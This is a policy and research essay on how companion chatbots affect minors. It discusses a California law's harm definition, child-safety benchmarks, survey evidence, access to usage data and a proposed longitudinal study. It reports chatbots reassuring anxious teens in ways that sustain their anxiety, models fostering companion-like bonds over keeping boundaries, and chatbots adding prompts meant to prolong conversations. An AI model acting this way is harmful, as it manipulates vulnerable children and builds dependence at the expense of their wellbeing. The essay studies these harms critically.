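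Kathleen Merikangas and colleagues (2010) found that about a third of American adolescents had had an anxiety disorder at some point. An anxious 14-year-old might ask a chatbot every night whether her friends secretly hate her, and the chatbot might reassure her each time. Therapists try to reduce this kind of reassurance because it relieves anxiety briefly but tends to keep it going. She would have trouble showing that the harm was severe, since she would feel better after every conversation and get worse only gradually.

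A character tells an autistic 16-year-old that they will always have each other. He believes it, and is distraught when the company retires the character. Some autistic teenagers would take the remark literally, though many would not. He is the most likely of the three to fall outside the definition, because the operator can argue that most 16-year-olds would have known better. But the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that about 1 in 31 children is autistic, so an operator with a million teenage users should expect more than 30,000 of them to be autistic.

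The Commission's 1983 policy on deception suggests one way to read the phrase. When a practice is aimed at a particular group, the Commission considers how it affects a reasonable member of that group. A California court could likewise consider the effect on a reasonable lonely teenager or a reasonable autistic one. Operators would still not be responsible for unreasonable reactions, such as a child being devastated when the chatbot declined to write his essay.

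Gradual losses are harder to fit into the definition. If a companion caused one in ten of a million teenage users to lose a close friend over a year, 100,000 friendships would be lost. Few of these teenagers would suffer severe harm, because someone with three friends instead of four is usually fine. The definition therefore leaves out a harm that is small for each child but very large in total.

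The foreseeability requirement is also a problem because a gradual loss is hard to foresee until someone has studied it, and the law doesn't require operators to follow children after a product's release. An operator that paid for such a study and found an effect would make the harm foreseeable, which gives operators a reason not to pay for one. However, the prohibitions on encouraging reliance and discouraging breaks apply without proof of a covered harm.

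### What benchmarks and surveys have found

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a method for scoring the replies. *Safe-Child-LLM*, by Junfeng Jiao and colleagues (2025), has 200 prompts, divided between two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. *SproutBench*, by Wenpeng Xing and colleagues (2025), has 1,283 prompts for three age groups from infancy to 18, covering risks such as emotional dependency. Among the 47 models tested on *SproutBench*, those that scored higher on interactivity tended to score lower on suitability for the child's age.

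*INTIMA*, by Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and colleagues (2025), deals more directly with companionship, though it isn't specific to children. Its 368 prompts test whether a model encourages a companion-like bond or maintains boundaries. All four models tested encouraged the bond much more often than they maintained boundaries. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these tests, so the methods are now more useful than the scores.

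Outsiders can run such tests without a company's help. *Letter from Sens Schiff and Padilla to FTC Chairman Ferguson* (2025), by California's two US senators, cites research in which suggestions meant to prolong the conversation appeared for nearly half of the prompts. But a benchmark measures the chatbot's replies, not their effect. A chatbot that always recommends talking to a friend will score well even if no teenager follows the advice.

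Surveys of young people reveal more about their lives, but most question them only once. Arthur Herbener and Malene Damholdt (2025) surveyed 1,599 Danish high school students and found that those who turned to chatbots for emotional support were lonelier than those who didn't use chatbots. Loneliness may have led them to the chatbots, as the Chinese survey by Huang and colleagues would suggest, or the chatbots may have made them lonelier.

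The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) also describes the scientific evidence on minors' use of chatbots as limited, but it identifies documented emotional and relational harms in minors and adults. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, published in November 2026, reported that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Experts told GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that more high-quality studies were needed.

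### What a measure of development would need

Measuring development means following what happens in children's lives outside the chatbot. The table suggests four outcomes.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friendships | Ask everyone in a school year to name their friends, and count the pairs who name each other | Friends at other schools or online |
| Sleep | Wrist sensors for a week, twice a year | Teenagers sleep less as they get older anyway |
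| Help-seeking | Ask whom they told about their last serious problem | Some had no serious problem |
| Making up after quarrels | Ask the teenager and a friend separately about their last quarrel | The worst quarrels may have ended the friendship |

Researchers need to know how each outcome normally changes with age. If a boy sleeps 40 minutes less at 15 than he did at 13, they need to know how much sleep other boys lose over the same two years before they blame the chatbot. They also need to measure his friendships before he first uses a companion chatbot, and to compare him with similar children who never use one. The follow-up has to last years, because a teenager can neglect a friend for months before losing her.

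Accurate records of use have to come from the companies. Douglas Parry and colleagues (2021) combined studies that compared people's estimates of their media use with electronic logs, and found a correlation of only about 0.38. A study that relies on teenagers' estimates could easily miss a real effect.

Adam's Law may make such records harder to get. It limits an operator's use and sharing of a child's personal information to a few purposes, such as providing the service and protecting users' safety. Research isn't one of them. The safety purpose might cover some studies, but a cautious operator would refuse to share the records. However, the law preserves parents' right to request their child's data, so a family could obtain the records and give them to researchers, ideally with the teenager's agreement.

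This data could otherwise be sold, as the bankruptcy of Character Technologies shows. The company sought bankruptcy protection in October 2026. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes plans to sell or license its models, training data and users' private conversations, with an auction scheduled for 1 December. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models, and argues that traces of the chats may remain in the models even if the chats are deleted.

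Those conversations may be the best surviving record of how minors used a companion app before the company barred them from open-ended chat. Deleting the conversations would protect the children but destroy evidence about what happened to them. A court could let approved researchers study a sealed copy with the names removed, but intimate conversations are hard to make anonymous, and the children never agreed to have theirs studied. Deletion is the better default, with an exception for families who choose to donate their records.

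### A study that researchers could run now

Researchers could recruit 6,000 children aged 12 from about 60 schools and follow them until they are 16. They would measure the four outcomes every six months and collect chatbot records from families who agreed. A study of this size is manageable, since the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, a US government project, began recruiting nearly 11,900 children aged 9 and 10 in 2016.

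If 30% dropped out, 4,200 would remain. If 12% of them used a chatbot for emotional support, as in Pew's survey, the study would end with about 500 such users and 3,700 others. Allowing for similarities among children at the same school, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between the two groups. If the number of close friends has a standard deviation of two, that is an average difference of about a third of a friend.

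A difference of that size still wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused it. Comparing users with non-users who were equally lonely at 12 would help, but other differences would remain. The researchers could add a trial when the children turn 14. Families whose children already used a companion would agree to have its memory and notifications either left on or switched off for six months, assigned at random. This is easier to justify than giving companions to children who don't have them.

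Even with 500 users, the trial would be small and could reliably detect only effects of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more. That would be enough to detect an effect as large as the Danish screen-time trial's, which was about half a standard deviation.

A study that began in autumn 2027 could report its first comparisons a year later and its last in 2031. Some of the apps would have disappeared by then, but later products will probably have the same features. The researchers should therefore record which features each child used, such as memory, romantic characters and messages that prompt the user to return.
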